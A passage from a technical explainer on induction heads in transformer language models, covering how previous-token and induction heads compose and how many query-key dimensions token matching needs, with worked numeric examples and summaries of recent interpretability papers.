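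Olsson and colleagues call the attention to B "prefix matching" and test for it on repeated sequences of random tokens. Once the head attends to B, its OV circuit copies B.

### From the first A to B

Suppose a text consists of a start marker followed by A B C A, and each distinct token has its own axis, so that A is (0, 1, 0, 0). The residual stream has eight coordinates at each position. The first four hold the token at that position, and the last four are empty until the previous-token head writes to them. This head attends one position back, and its OV circuit copies the first four coordinates from that position into the last four at the current position.

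| Position | Token | First four coordinates | Last four coordinates | Logit from position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 10 |
| 4 | C | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 |
| 5 | A | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |

The induction head forms its queries from the first four coordinates and its keys from the last four, and multiplies their dot product by 10. The query at position 5 is A, and only the key at position 3 contains A, so B gets 99.98% of the weight. If the keys came from the first four coordinates instead, the second A would attend to the first A and to itself.

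The value weights read the first four coordinates, so the head passes on B rather than the copy of A. Olsson and colleagues point out that the attended token itself hardly matters for an induction head's attention pattern, although it determines what the head copies.

The start marker also prevents a false match. Without it, the first A would be at position 1, where the previous-token head can attend only to that same A. The head would write a copy of A into A's own vector, so the second A would split its attention between the first A and B. The formula for a two-layer model's output in Wang and Sato (2025), *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, counts this false match as one extra occurrence.

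### The four terms of the logit

In a real model, tokens and copies share coordinates. Let e_A be the vector of token A, W_OV the OV circuit of the previous-token head, and W_QK the query-key matrix of the induction head. Ignoring normalisation and position vectors, a candidate position with token B, preceded by A′, has the residual vector e_B + W_OV e_A′. The current position, with token A preceded by Z, has e_A + W_OV e_Z. Placing W_QK between the two vectors gives a logit with four terms.

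| Term | What it compares |
|---|---|
| e_Aᵀ W_QK e_B | The current token and the candidate |
| e_Aᵀ W_QK W_OV e_A′ | The current token and the token before the candidate |
| (W_OV e_Z)ᵀ W_QK e_B | The token before the current one and the candidate |
| (W_OV e_Z)ᵀ W_QK W_OV e_A′ | The token before the current one and the token before the candidate |

For induction, e_Aᵀ W_QK W_OV e_A′ should be large when A and A′ are the same token and small otherwise. The other terms should vary little along a row, or they will interfere with the match. In the example they are all zero.

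Models that fill in masked tokens need a different term in the attention logit. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) examined six masked diffusion language models, which can predict a missing token from the text on both sides of it. The position to be predicted contains only a mask token, which is the same everywhere and so can't specify which token to match. The previous-token head therefore has to copy A into the query at the mask as well as into the key at B. In these models' induction heads, the term with an earlier head's output in both the query and the key contributed 2.7 to 8.3 to the logit, while every other term contributed less than 2.4. An ordinary language model can form the query directly from the current token, so it mainly needs K-composition, although some GPT-2 heads may use Q-composition to copy positions.

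### Building the match from outer products

One way to get the right term is to give W_QK a separate part for each token:

W_QK = β(e_A(W_OV e_A)ᵀ + e_B(W_OV e_B)ᵀ + e_C(W_OV e_C)ᵀ + …).

Each part is an outer product, a rank-one matrix made from two vectors. The part for A adds to the attention score when the query contains A and the key contains the previous-token head's copy of A. If the token vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are their copies, the useful term equals β when A and A′ are the same token and zero otherwise. In the example, β is 10, so the sum is a four-by-four block with 10 on its diagonal.

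Wang and Sato take this form from earlier work, which calls the matrix an associative memory because it stores pairs of vectors. Their sum covers only trigger tokens, which always have the same successor within a given sequence. Each token in the sum adds one to the rank, so a head can match a full vocabulary only approximately. Approximate matching, as with the negative match in GPT-2's early heads, needs far fewer dimensions.

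The same construction builds the previous-token head from one outer product per position, so its rank is T − 1 for a text of T tokens. The circle and rotary heads perform a one-step shift with a much lower rank.

Olsson and colleagues describe the useful term without listing tokens. They write it as Id ⊗ h_prev ⊗ W. The identity, Id, leaves each query's content at its own position, h_prev moves the key's content one position forward, and W compares the two. In matrix form, the logits are

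X W (P X)ᵀ,

where X has one row per token vector, P is the previous-token head's attention pattern and W is W_QK W_OV. In the ideal case, W is β times the identity on the part of the residual stream that holds tokens. Any vector there then matches its own copy, even if the token never appeared in training.

Olsson and colleagues require only that W have positive eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a direction that W only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor, so a vector along an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue has a positive score with itself. All the induction heads in their earlier study of small attention-only models had this term.

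Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee a correct match, however. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) has two eigenvalues of 1, but it gives the token (1, 0) a score of 1 with itself and 2 with the perpendicular token (0, 1). A head with this matrix would attend more to the wrong token. Positive eigenvalues are good evidence that a head matches tokens on the whole, but finding which tokens it confuses requires checking the scores for individual pairs.

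### A permutation that depends on the text

The next table shows where an ideal induction head attends in two texts. Both begin with a start marker and A B C D, then repeat the four tokens, one in the same order and the other in a different order.

| Query position | Repeated in order | Attends to | Repeated out of order | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Start, A, B, C, D | 1 | Start, A, B, C, D | 1 |
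| 6 | A | 3 | C | 5 |
| 7 | B | 4 | A | 3 |
| 8 | C | 5 | D | 6 |
| 9 | D | 6 | B | 4 |

In both texts, each of the last four rows attends to a different column from 3 to 6. The weights are the same, but the order of the columns changes with the text. A previous-token head would attend to positions 5, 6, 7 and 8 in these rows regardless of the tokens. When a block of m distinct tokens repeats in order, the induction head attends m − 1 positions back in every row of the second copy, so the pattern looks like a shift whose offset depends on the length of the block.

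The first five rows have no match. If all their logits were equal, they would spread their attention evenly. Trained induction heads usually attend to the first token in such rows, so the start marker's logit must be well above zero but well below that of a match. For a random block of 50 distinct tokens repeated twice, a start marker with a logit of 8.5 gets at least 99% of the weight in the first copy. A match then needs a logit of about 13.1 to get 99% in the second copy. Both logits are within the range that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma.

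The result is a partial permutation. With the start marker, the text has 101 positions, and the ideal pattern sends 51 rows to the first column and the other 50 to different columns. Its singular values are √51, or about 7.1, and fifty 1s, so its rank is 51 and its effective rank at 95% is 46. An ideal one-step shift over the same text has an effective rank of 95. The stable rank is only 1.98, compared with 50.5 for the shift, because the shared fallback column produces one large singular value. An induction head can therefore have a low stable rank even when about half its rows each attend to a different token.

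Trained heads come close to this pattern in the repeated part of a text. Olsson and colleagues report prefix-matching scores of 0.75, 0.85 and 0.94 on repeated random tokens for three heads in a 13-billion-parameter model. They chose these heads as examples of literal copying, translation and abstract pattern matching, so the scores may not be typical.

### The blocks in a trained two-layer model

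In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer and found both steps in its weights. The model had two attention layers with one head each, no feed-forward networks, a vocabulary of 32 tokens and 32 learned position vectors. Each text listed item-label pairs and ended with one of the items, whose label the model had to predict.

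Each query-key matrix gives a score to every pair of token and position vectors, including the transformed copies that the first head writes. In the first layer, the large scores lie just below the diagonal of the block that compares positions with positions, so each position attends to the one before it. In the second layer, the large scores lie on the diagonal of the block that compares current tokens with the first head's copies. This diagonal is the sum of outer products described above, with one entry for each of the 32 tokens. The rest of each matrix contains some noise from the random starting weights and from training.

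Exact versions of the first and second blocks would have ranks 31 and 32, respectively. Each head is therefore simple to describe, but its rank is not low relative to the size of its task.

Muşat and colleagues then analysed the training of a simplified model. The model keeps each layer's output in separate coordinates and uses a single full-size matrix in place of the query and key weights. Items, labels and positions are random vectors of D numbers. A label's position vector is its item's position vector with the two halves swapped, so the first head can find the item by undoing the swap.

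The simplified model has 28D² weights. Muşat and colleagues proved that if the weights start at zero and the model trains on the full data distribution, the weights stay within a 19-dimensional subspace, so 19 numbers describe the whole model throughout training. Only three of these become large.

| Parameter | Matrix it multiplies | Effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₃ | Swap of the two halves | Each label attends to its item | D |
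| β₂ | Identity | The final item attends to the label that holds its copy | D |
| γ₃ | Identity | The model outputs the attended label | D |

When Muşat and colleagues fixed the other 16 parameters at zero, the induction head still formed, slightly faster than before.

The numbers 19 and 3 are counts of training parameters, not ranks. If D were 64, the model would have 114,688 weights and three numbers would describe the circuit, but each of those numbers would multiply a rank-64 matrix. Changing β₂ from 1 to 10 multiplies all 64 singular values of its block by 10 and leaves the rank unchanged.

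In the proof, the rank is so high because rotating the item and label vectors does not change the distribution of the data. The average gradient must therefore act the same way in all their directions, and only multiples of the identity do this. A block of lower rank would match some directions and ignore others, which the symmetry rules out. Real token vectors do not have this symmetry, and real heads cannot have full-size query-key matrices, so the theorem does not show what rank a language model would learn.

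Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, found the same division of labour in models that use standard attention. Each input is a list of random vectors followed by a query that correlates with one of them, and the model must predict the vector that came after the match. In a two-layer model based on Llama 3, the loss stayed flat, then dropped suddenly as the first layer's score for previous-token attention and the second layer's score for induction rose close to 1. Gonon and colleagues varied the depth from 2 to 32 layers and the input length up to 1,024 vectors. In some settings the models failed to learn the task, but every model that solved it had high scores for both kinds of head.

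Gonon and colleagues also froze the attention layers and trained only new input and output layers on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. The model learned the new task quickly, which suggests that the attention layers had learned a general matching rule rather than a list of stored vectors. However, the new input layer could also have learned to map the characters to directions that the heads already matched well.

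They also studied why attention becomes sharp. In a simplified attention model, they proved under certain technical conditions that if gradient descent drives the training loss to zero, the weights keep growing logarithmically. The direction of the weights approaches the one that gives the match the widest margin over its competitors. The logit gap therefore keeps increasing, even after the head has learned where to attend.

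### When the previous-token head is blurred

Real previous-token heads often put some weight on other tokens. In the form X W (P X)ᵀ, this spreads each row of P over several positions, so more than one position receives a copy of A. Suppose the head gives 0.6 of its weight to the previous token and 0.2 each to the current token and the one two back. B then holds a copy of A scaled by 0.6, while the first A, the token after B and the second A each hold a copy scaled by 0.2.

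With 100 visible positions and a match strength of 10, a perfect previous-token head would let the induction head put 99.6% of its weight on B. With the blurred head, B's logit falls from 10 to 6 and three competitors have logits of 2, so B gets only 77%. Increasing the match strength to about 18 brings B back to about 99.6%. The induction head can therefore have a sharper pattern than the previous-token head it depends on, as long as that head gives the previous token clearly more weight than any other.

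A stronger match does not help if the early head attends mostly to the current token. The first and second A then hold equally strong copies of A, both stronger than any copy at B, so the induction head would attend to them instead of B.

An induction head can start to form while the previous-token head still spreads its attention widely. For a version of the simplified model with only its three main parameters, Muşat and colleagues proved that the output parameter γ₃ reaches one half first, then the matching parameter β₂, and then α₃, which controls the first head. Before training, the first head attends evenly, so each label already holds a faint copy of its item, which is enough for the second head to begin learning to match. The total time grows with the square of the number of item-label pairs, because longer lists make the copies fainter. The proof assumes that the input vectors are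 perpendicular and that the correct answer is always the last label in the list.

In one of Wang and Sato's constructions, the blur worsens along the text because the early head gives the previous token a logit of 1 and all other visible tokens a logit of 0. The previous token gets 23% of the weight at position 10 but under 3% at position 100. Suppose A is followed by B at position 10 and later by C. C's vector contains a copy of the A just before it and a fainter copy of the earlier A, but the early head spreads its attention over more tokens at C than at B. If neither pair was in the training data, the blur alone makes the model rank C above B when C appears at positions 12 to 14, and B above C when C appears later.

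The way a model represents position can cause a similar problem. Wang and Sato trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens. When each absolute position had its own vector, the early head failed to learn most of the associations between neighbouring positions after position 128. If A and B first appeared together in the second half, B often did not receive a copy of A, so the induction head could not find B. With vectors for relative distance, the model learned more than 90% of the associations it needed. But this model linked relative distance to particular tokens, so it could fail on tokens outside its training data.

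### When there are several earlier matches

If both heads are sharp and A has appeared several times, every token that followed A gets the same logit. Wang and Sato prove that the induction head then divides its weight equally among these tokens. If A was followed by B three times and by C once, B receives three quarters of the weight and C one quarter, regardless of where they appeared.

Such a row no longer attends to a single column, but the output may not change. In the third copy of a repeated block, each token has two earlier matches and gives half its weight to each. Both are followed by the same token, so the head copies the same content as it would with one match.

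To test the case where the continuations differ, Wang and Sato trained a model on pairs of capitals and countries, then gave it prompts in which the same capital was followed by two different words, neither of which the model had learned to associate with that capital. As one word became more common in the prompt, the model predicted it more often, and the preference switched when the counts were about equal. At equal counts, the model was also more likely to predict neither word and use an association from training instead. That fits an even split, which halves the boost each word receives. But the model also used associations from training more often when one word almost always followed the capital, which the formula does not explain.

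A head can also compare more than one token. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel et al., 2026) constructs a model whose first layer has k heads, which copy the tokens from one to k positions back. The second layer compares the latest k tokens with the k tokens before each candidate. Its query-key matrix has one scaled identity block for each of the k token comparisons, so its rank is k times the vocabulary size.

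Each matching token adds to the logit, so partial matches also receive some attention. Suppose k is 2, and one candidate matches both tokens, five match one and fifty match neither. If each matching token adds 3 to the logit, the full match gets 73% of the attention, the partial matches share 18% and the rest share 9%. If each adds 6, the full match gets 99%.

Sharper attention does not always improve prediction. A long context may have appeared only once before, and a single occurrence is weak evidence about what will follow now. In D'Angelo and colleagues' experiments without a start marker, trained models used partial matches to draw on more of the text. With a start marker, they could also give the marker a fixed logit, which acts like adding a few imaginary observations of every token. If the marker's logit equals that of a match, one match gets half the weight and nine matches share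 90% (ignoring the other positions). When the probabilities for different contexts were unrelated, trained models with a start marker performed as well as the best possible predictor. An induction head may therefore attend diffusely because that suits its data, not because it has too few dimensions.

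## How many dimensions does matching tokens need?

GPT-2's heads have only 64 dimensions, so they cannot give each of the model's 50,257 tokens its own axis. They can still tell tokens apart because each token's query vector only has to overlap much more with its own key vector than with those of other tokens. The vectors don't have to be perpendicular, and the number of tokens a head can distinguish this way grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

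### Random codes

Suppose every token has a random code of length 1 in r dimensions, and a head multiplies the dot product of two codes by a logit scale β. A code's dot product with itself is 1, so a matching token has a logit of β. Its dot product with another token's code averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√r. With 64 dimensions this is 0.125, so if β is 16, most non-matching tokens have logits between −4 and 4.

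Softmax gives the most weight to the competitors that happen to have the largest overlaps. If the overlaps follow a normal distribution, e raised to a competitor's logit averages e^(β²/2r). Here that average is e², or about 7.4, compared with 1 for a perpendicular code. A thousand competitors therefore add up to about 7,400, while the match contributes e¹⁶, or about 8.9 million, and receives about 0.999 of the attention. A logit of 16 is well within the range that Veličković and colleagues measured in Gemma 7B.

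The table shows the share of attention that goes to 1,000 competitors when β is 16. The last column uses the exact distribution for codes of length 1 instead of the normal distribution.

| Dimensions | Leakage, normal approximation | Leakage, exact distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 25% | 4.9% |
| 32 | 0.61% | 0.42% |
| 64 | 0.083% | 0.079% |
| 128 | 0.031% | 0.030% |
| 1,001 (perpendicular codes) | 0.011% | 0.011% |

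Most of the benefit comes from the first few dozen dimensions. *Performance-Efficiency Tradeoffs in Transformers* (2025) proves that increasing the head dimension brings diminishing returns under softmax, particularly for long sequences.

The normal approximation also gives a rule of thumb. For n competitors, the ratio of their total weight to the match's weight is about

n e^(β²/2r − β).

A larger β raises the match's logit, but it also magnifies accidental overlaps. The ratio is smallest when β equals r, where it is n e^(−r/2). Keeping it to ε therefore takes

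r ≥ 2 ln(n/ε)

dimensions. For 1,000 competitors and 1% leakage, this is about 23. Each tenfold increase in the number of competitors adds 4.6 dimensions, so a million competitors need about 37.

This rule uses a Gaussian approximation for random codes. It overestimates the dimensions needed because a normal distribution allows overlaps greater than 1, which codes of length 1 cannot have. With the exact distribution and β still at 23, about 15 dimensions are enough on average. Trained codes also need not be random, and with huge logits, codes on a two-dimensional circle can separate 1,000 positions. The rule therefore gives a sufficient number of dimensions at moderate logits, not the minimum.

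In these formulas, n is the number of competitors in the text, not the size of the vocabulary. Vocabulary size mainly affects how much the most easily confused pair overlaps. In 64 dimensions, 50,257 random codes form about 1.3 billion pairs, and the closest pair overlaps by about 0.66. Even for that pair, a β of 16 gives a logit gap of 5.4, so the wrong token gets about 0.5% as much weight as the right one.

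### Arbitrary pairs cost more than copies

*A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (Adler, 2025) uses random codes for a harder task, in which each of m items has to attend to a different, arbitrarily chosen target. The query weights map each item to its target's code. If every item has its own axis in the residual stream, one head with a dimension proportional to log m can separate all the targets.

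The task becomes harder when the residual stream has fewer dimensions (d) than there are items (m), because a head reading one item also picks up traces of others. Adler proves that for some pairings, the total key dimension of all the heads must grow at least in proportion to (m log m)/d.

In experiments with 64 to 512 items and 16 to 64 residual dimensions, the smallest total number of head dimensions that worked followed this formula closely (R² = 0.944). Each head had 5 to 24 dimensions, with a median of 11. One wide head often failed where several narrow ones succeeded with a smaller total. These models picked targets by comparing the highest score from any head with a threshold. With softmax, they needed more dimensions, but several heads still did better than one. The same was true of a full transformer layer that used GPT-2's token vectors on a task similar to induction.

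Induction should need fewer dimensions than matching arbitrary pairs, because every token matches a copy of itself and the head doesn't have to store a separate target for each one. It can project all token vectors into the same small space, which roughly preserves most of their overlaps. This assumes that the previous-token head writes its copies consistently enough for one projection to line them up with the original tokens.

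### Searches that need every dimension

Low rank seriously limits an attention head when its inputs are points in a continuous space. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (Amsel, Yehudai and Bruna, 2024) studies a head that receives several points on a sphere in d dimensions and must return the one nearest to a query. A single full-rank head can do this to any accuracy, for any number of points, by using a large multiple of each point's dot product with the query as the logit.

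A single layer of low-rank heads cannot do this efficiently, even with only two points to choose from. Amsel and colleagues prove that for a relative squared error of ε, the number of rank-r heads must grow roughly as (d/r)^(1/ε). The proof holds however the head turns the query and its r numbers per key into attention weights, so RoPE and other standard position encodings don't help.

The reason is that every coordinate contributes equally to the answer. To choose between two random points, a head has to compare their dot products with the query, each of which is a sum over all d coordinates. A head that reads half the coordinates picks the right point about 75% of the time. A head that reads 64 out of 768 is right about 59% of the time, not much better than guessing.

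Amsel and colleagues also trained standard transformers on 16 random points in 64 dimensions. For each point, the models had to return the farthest point, since the nearest would be the point itself. One-layer models learned the task only with heads of rank 64. Even 128 heads of rank 32 failed, although they had 64 times as many parameters as a single full-rank head. The full-rank heads learned almost exactly the expected solution, in which the query-key matrix is the identity times a negative number. The magnitude of that number was above 1,000.

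Adding layers helped the low-rank models, but they still did worse than the full-rank ones. In two-layer models with equal numbers of parameters, the full-rank models stayed accurate as the number of points grew, while the low-rank models got worse. Amsel and colleagues conjecture that no low-rank transformer of fixed size can solve the task for every number of points, however many layers it has. For two points, they give a two-layer construction that works with rank-one heads, but the number of heads it needs is proportional to d³.

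*Customizing the Inductive Biases of Softmax Attention using Structured Matrices* (Kuang, Amsel and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar limit in a different task. Each prompt lists random input vectors, each followed by a label that is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates. The weights change from prompt to prompt, so the model must infer them from the examples to predict the label of the final input. Transformers with six layers and eight heads per layer could do this only when the head dimension was nearly as large as the input dimension.

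A second comparison suggests that the models failed because of low rank rather than model size or the number of heads. With 512 residual dimensions, a model with eight heads of dimension 64 failed, while one with a single head of dimension 512 learned the task. When Kuang and colleagues gave each of eight heads a full-rank query-key matrix built from few parameters, the model needed only 256 residual dimensions to learn the task.

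### Exact matches and close calls

The right answer stands out much more in token matching than in the search with 16 points in 64 dimensions. In token matching, the query and the right key have the same code, so they overlap by 1. In the search, the right answer is the best of 15 random candidates. Its overlap with the query averages about 0.22 in magnitude, and the runner-up's about 0.16. Estimating these overlaps from half the coordinates introduces errors of around 0.125, twice the gap between the best candidate and the runner-up. Points in a continuous space can also be arbitrarily close together, whereas a fixed vocabulary has a closest pair of codes, which training can push apart.

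Between these extremes are matches that are similar but not identical. If the query and its match overlap by ρ instead of 1, the rule of thumb becomes

r ≥ 2 ln(n/ε)/ρ².

In one of Gonon and colleagues' settings, the query is 0.69 times the vector it has to match, plus noise. If the noise makes the query as long as that vector, ρ is about 0.69, and matching against 1,000 competitors takes 48 dimensions instead of 23. For the 16-point search, ρ is 0.22 and the formula gives about 300 dimensions, far more than the 64 available. The formula doesn't apply literally there, because a head that reads all 64 coordinates makes no errors, but it shows why such a head needs all of them.

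Induction in a language model is much closer to exact matching, because the current token and the earlier one come from the same finite vocabulary and start with the same vector. Amsel and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs rely on inputs spread evenly in all directions, whereas text is discrete. Kuang and colleagues write that language modelling doesn't seem to suffer from the low-rank bottleneck.

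The match is rarely perfect. Earlier layers add context to the residual stream before an induction head reads it, so two occurrences of a word no longer have identical vectors. Related tokens, such as "cat" and "cats", may also have similar codes. If two codes overlap by 0.8 and β is 16, the logit gap is 3.2, and the related token gets about 4% as much weight as the exact match. Ten such tokens would together get more than a quarter of the attention.

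This may be useful when the head's job is to match meanings. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes token heads, which copy the next token, from concept heads, which copy meaningful units. Concept heads are mostly in early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers. In the language model OLMo-2-7B, some of the strongest concept heads had scored highly on token copying earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token heads. The pattern was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

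Matching by category can also take fewer dimensions than exact matching, because the head has fewer things to tell apart. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) studies a model that classifies an image by comparing it with labelled examples in the prompt. Although images are continuous, the head only has to find examples of the right class, not the single nearest image. Once a low-dimensional geometry had formed in the model, 23% of its induction heads gave the most attention to examples of the right class in over 80% of cases.

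### Models with smaller queries and keys

Several experiments directly reduce the query-key dimension, usually to save memory, because a language model stores the keys of all earlier tokens as it generates text. In *Thin Keys, Full Values*, Yao and Wang (2026) trained models with smaller queries and keys but full-size values.

Yao and Wang's first task was to copy the token from eight positions back in a sequence of 64. A two-layer model with four heads per layer reached 100% accuracy with one dimension per head, though it took 300 epochs of training instead of 200. They report only the model's accuracy, and the model could combine its eight heads, so this result doesn't show that any single head produced a sharp shift.

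The second task is closer to induction. The model read eight key-value pairs made from 16 different tokens, then one of the keys, and had to give the matching value. Four-layer models with one dimension per head got 65.2% right, and those with two or more got 100%. The rule of thumb for random codes gives about 15 dimensions here, but two are enough if the codes are well spaced. Sixteen codes spaced evenly around a circle are 22.5 degrees apart, and a logit of about 70 then keeps the leakage to 1%. The model may not have needed so large a logit, since an answer counts as correct whenever it is the most probable one. Learning was slower with fewer dimensions, taking 1,900 epochs with two per head and 1,000 with 16.

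Yao and Wang also trained 125-million-parameter Llama-based language models on Wikipedia text. The table shows the effect on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text.

| Dimensions per head | Perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 22.80 | – |
| 16 | 23.77 | 4.3% |
| 8 | 24.45 | 7.2% |
| 4 | 25.30 | 11.0% |

These models read 512 tokens at a time, and the rule of thumb gives 22 dimensions for that length at 1% leakage. The modest loss at 16 dimensions is consistent with this, but perplexity averages over all tokens, and only some depend on copying. Yao and Wang acknowledge that in-context learning may be more sensitive to the query-key dimension than perplexity is, but they did not measure induction in these models.

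To explain their results, they argue that the number of dimensions a head needs grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns it must distinguish. They estimate that number of patterns at about 256 for language, partly because eight dimensions per head worked well and 2⁸ is 256, so the agreement between prediction and result is partly circular.

In a second test with language, Kuang and colleagues trained models whose heads compared nearby tokens using all 64 dimensions, but compared tokens in different halves of a 1,024-character text using only 32. These models predicted text better than standard ones at every size tested. But their tokens were single characters, and distinguishing a small set of characters takes far fewer dimensions than distinguishing 50,000 tokens.

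### Cutting dimensions after training

A trained model is much less tolerant of losing dimensions. When Yao and Wang used an SVD to reduce the rank of GPT-2's key weights from 768 to 192 in every layer, without retraining, perplexity rose by 26%. The same cut to the query weights raised it by 181%, and cutting both raised it from 24.9 to 91.0. But when they cut only the keys and then briefly retrained the query and key weights, perplexity was just 1.8% higher than in an uncut model retrained the same way. In Mistral-7B, a larger model, reducing the rank of the key weights from 1,024 to 256 raised perplexity by 17.1% before retraining and 2.0% after.

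Yao and Wang describe a rank of 192 as 16 dimensions per head, but this is only an average. The cut applies to the key weights of all 12 heads together, so each head's own 64 columns can still have rank 64. The experiment therefore shows that heads in the same layer can share key directions. Only the experiments with models trained from scratch test whether a single head can match tokens with 16 dimensions.

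Which dimensions are kept also matters. A truncated SVD of the weights keeps the directions with the largest singular values, which may not be the ones that separate the matching key from the others. *DimPO* (2026) instead learns a projection of queries and keys, trained to preserve which keys score highest for each query.

RoPE also makes it harder to reduce the dimension of queries and keys. *RACE* (2026) explains that a reduction can become part of the model's weights only if it happens before the rotation, but the logits depend on the queries and keys after the rotation. This matters for rotary previous-token heads, whose queries and keys can have rank one before rotation but still need many pairs of coordinates.

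*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) comes closest to measuring how well a trained language model copies with fewer query-key dimensions. It studies retrieval heads, which find and copy a fact planted in a long text. In OLMo, setting 16 of the 128 rotary dimensions to zero in a single retrieval head changed nothing. Doing so in the top 30 retrieval heads lowered recall from 100% to 88.5% on texts of 4,096 tokens. Recall collapsed when the retrieval heads were disabled completely, so the heads kept most of their retrieval ability after losing an eighth of their dimensions. The model was not retrained after this change. Retraining recovered most of the loss in Yao and Wang's experiments, so the heads might need fewer dimensions than this result suggests.

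## Do induction heads in large pretrained models match through a small shared subspace?

On repeated text, induction heads in large pretrained models largely match through a shared subspace, although calling it small is more accurate for GPT-2 than for most larger models. In GPT-2 small, induction heads can still copy when their keys use only 50 of the 768 residual dimensions, and copying gets much worse without those 50. In *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, Song, Xu and Zhong (2024) call the shared subspace a "bridge subspace" because previous-token heads write to it and induction heads read from it.

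### Three scores in a small copying model

Song and colleagues first trained a two-layer transformer with rotary position embeddings, one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks. Each text had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 64, and contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens twice. Some tokens were much more common than others. To test whether the model had learned to copy in general, they used longer segments in which every token was equally likely.

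Multiplying the second head's query-key matrix by the first head's OV circuit gives the matrix W described earlier, which compares the current token with copies of earlier ones. The diagonal score is the average diagonal entry of W minus the average of all its entries, divided by the standard deviation of all its entries. It is high when W resembles a multiple of the identity plus noise. If the entries average about zero, the score can't exceed the square root of W's rank, which is 8 for a head of dimension 64.

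The subspace matching score compares the ten strongest directions from which the second head reads its keys with the ten strongest directions to which the first head writes. It is the highest cosine similarity between a linear combination of one set and a linear combination of the other. A single shared direction is therefore enough for a score of 1, and two random sets would score about 0.67 in this model's 64 dimensions. Averaging over all ten directions gave similar results.

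The token matching ratio is the share of tokens that W matches more strongly with themselves than with other tokens. It uses token vectors alone, so position cannot affect it.

At first the model learned only which tokens were common. At around 2,000 training steps, its error on the new kind of text fell abruptly, and the diagonal and subspace scores jumped at the same time. The token matching ratio also rose, and the first head began attending to the previous token even in random text. A one-layer model had not learned to copy after 20,000 steps.

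More training alone does not produce this alignment. When the model trained on a fixed pool of 1,000 repeated segments, the scores jumped as before. With a pool of 100, it memorised the segments, failed to copy new ones and showed a very different pattern of scores.

### The bridge in pretrained models

Song and colleagues then looked for the same alignment in ten pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. They ranked heads by their attention on blocks of 25 random tokens repeated once, and kept up to ten previous-token heads and ten induction heads from pairs with a diagonal score of at least 2.3. For comparison, two random, unrelated circuits in GPT-2 would usually score within 0.1 of zero. GPT-2's best-matched pair was L4H11, the sharp previous-token head discussed earlier, and the induction head L5H1.

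A good match between two heads does not prove that they communicate. The list of previous-token heads in GPT-2 includes L9H3, which is in too late a layer to feed any of the ten listed induction heads.

Swapping weights between heads gives stronger evidence. When Song and colleagues shuffled the query-key matrices among a model's selected induction heads, the probability of the correct token fell only mildly, but it fell sharply when they replaced those matrices with ones from random other heads. The OV circuits of previous-token heads were similarly interchangeable. The heads therefore seem to share a code for the previous token, rather than each pair having its own.

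They found the bridge subspace by stacking the query-key matrices of the induction heads and using an SVD to pick the strongest directions on the key side. They then edited the quarter of all heads with the highest induction scores, which is 36 heads in GPT-2. One edit restricted these heads to forming keys from the bridge subspace, and the other restricted them to forming keys from everything outside it. The test gave each model a random segment twice and measured how accurately it predicted a third repetition. Accuracy fell slightly when the keys came only from the bridge subspace and heavily when they excluded it.

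The results were similar on three other tasks: repeating words in capitals, working out who receives an object in a sentence, and sorting objects into categories from examples.

### Small compared with the model, but not always with a head

The bridge has 50 dimensions in GPT-2, and in the other models its dimension is about 5% of the residual stream's width. The table compares the bridge's dimension with the head dimension and with the maximum number of key directions that the selected induction heads could read in total.

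| Model | Width | Head dimension | Bridge | Most key directions available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 64 | 50 | 640 |
| Gemma-7B | 3,072 | 256 | 150 | 1,792 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 128 | 200 | 1,280 |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 128 | 200 | 256 |
| Falcon-7B | 4,544 | 64 | 220 | 64 |

The clearest evidence for a small shared subspace comes from GPT-2, where the bridge is narrower than a single head yet supports copying across 36 heads. A subspace this small is plausible for random codes, since the earlier rule of thumb gives about 18 dimensions for 100 competitors at 1% leakage. In Llama-2-7B, the bridge is narrow compared with the ten heads together but wider than any one of them, so the edit doesn't show that a head can match with fewer than its 128 dimensions.

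In Falcon-7B, the result follows partly from the architecture. All the heads in a Falcon layer share one set of key weights, and all ten selected induction heads are in layer 5. Their keys can therefore read only 64 directions, and the 220-direction bridge includes all 64. Keeping only the bridge leaves these heads unchanged, and removing it erases their keys. The test is also weak for Mistral, because its six selected heads have only two sets of key weights between them.

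Even in GPT-2, the other directions may still contain information about the previous token, despite the drop in accuracy without the bridge. The bridge consists of the directions with the largest weights, so removing it also shrinks the logits. Suppose a match has a logit of 16, a quarter of which comes from outside the bridge. Without the bridge, the logit is 4, and the match gets only about 35% of the attention against 100 competitors with logits of zero. It still ranks first, but the attention is no longer sharp. Rescaling the remaining logits would show whether the other directions can still identify the match.

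Similarly, the success of the bridge alone shows only that this subspace is sufficient for the tested tasks. Other subspaces might be sufficient too, and three quarters of each model's heads kept all their directions. Heads could also use different directions to match phrases or meanings in ordinary text.

Song and colleagues did not test the bridge in the largest models, Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-70B. Instead, they removed whole induction heads and measured accuracy on school math problems. Removing 250 induction heads lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy from 59% to 1%, compared with 50% after removing 250 random heads. Llama-3-70B's accuracy fell from 89% to 51%, compared with 87% after removing random heads. These results show that induction heads matter in these models, but not how they match tokens.

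### Copying a position instead of a token

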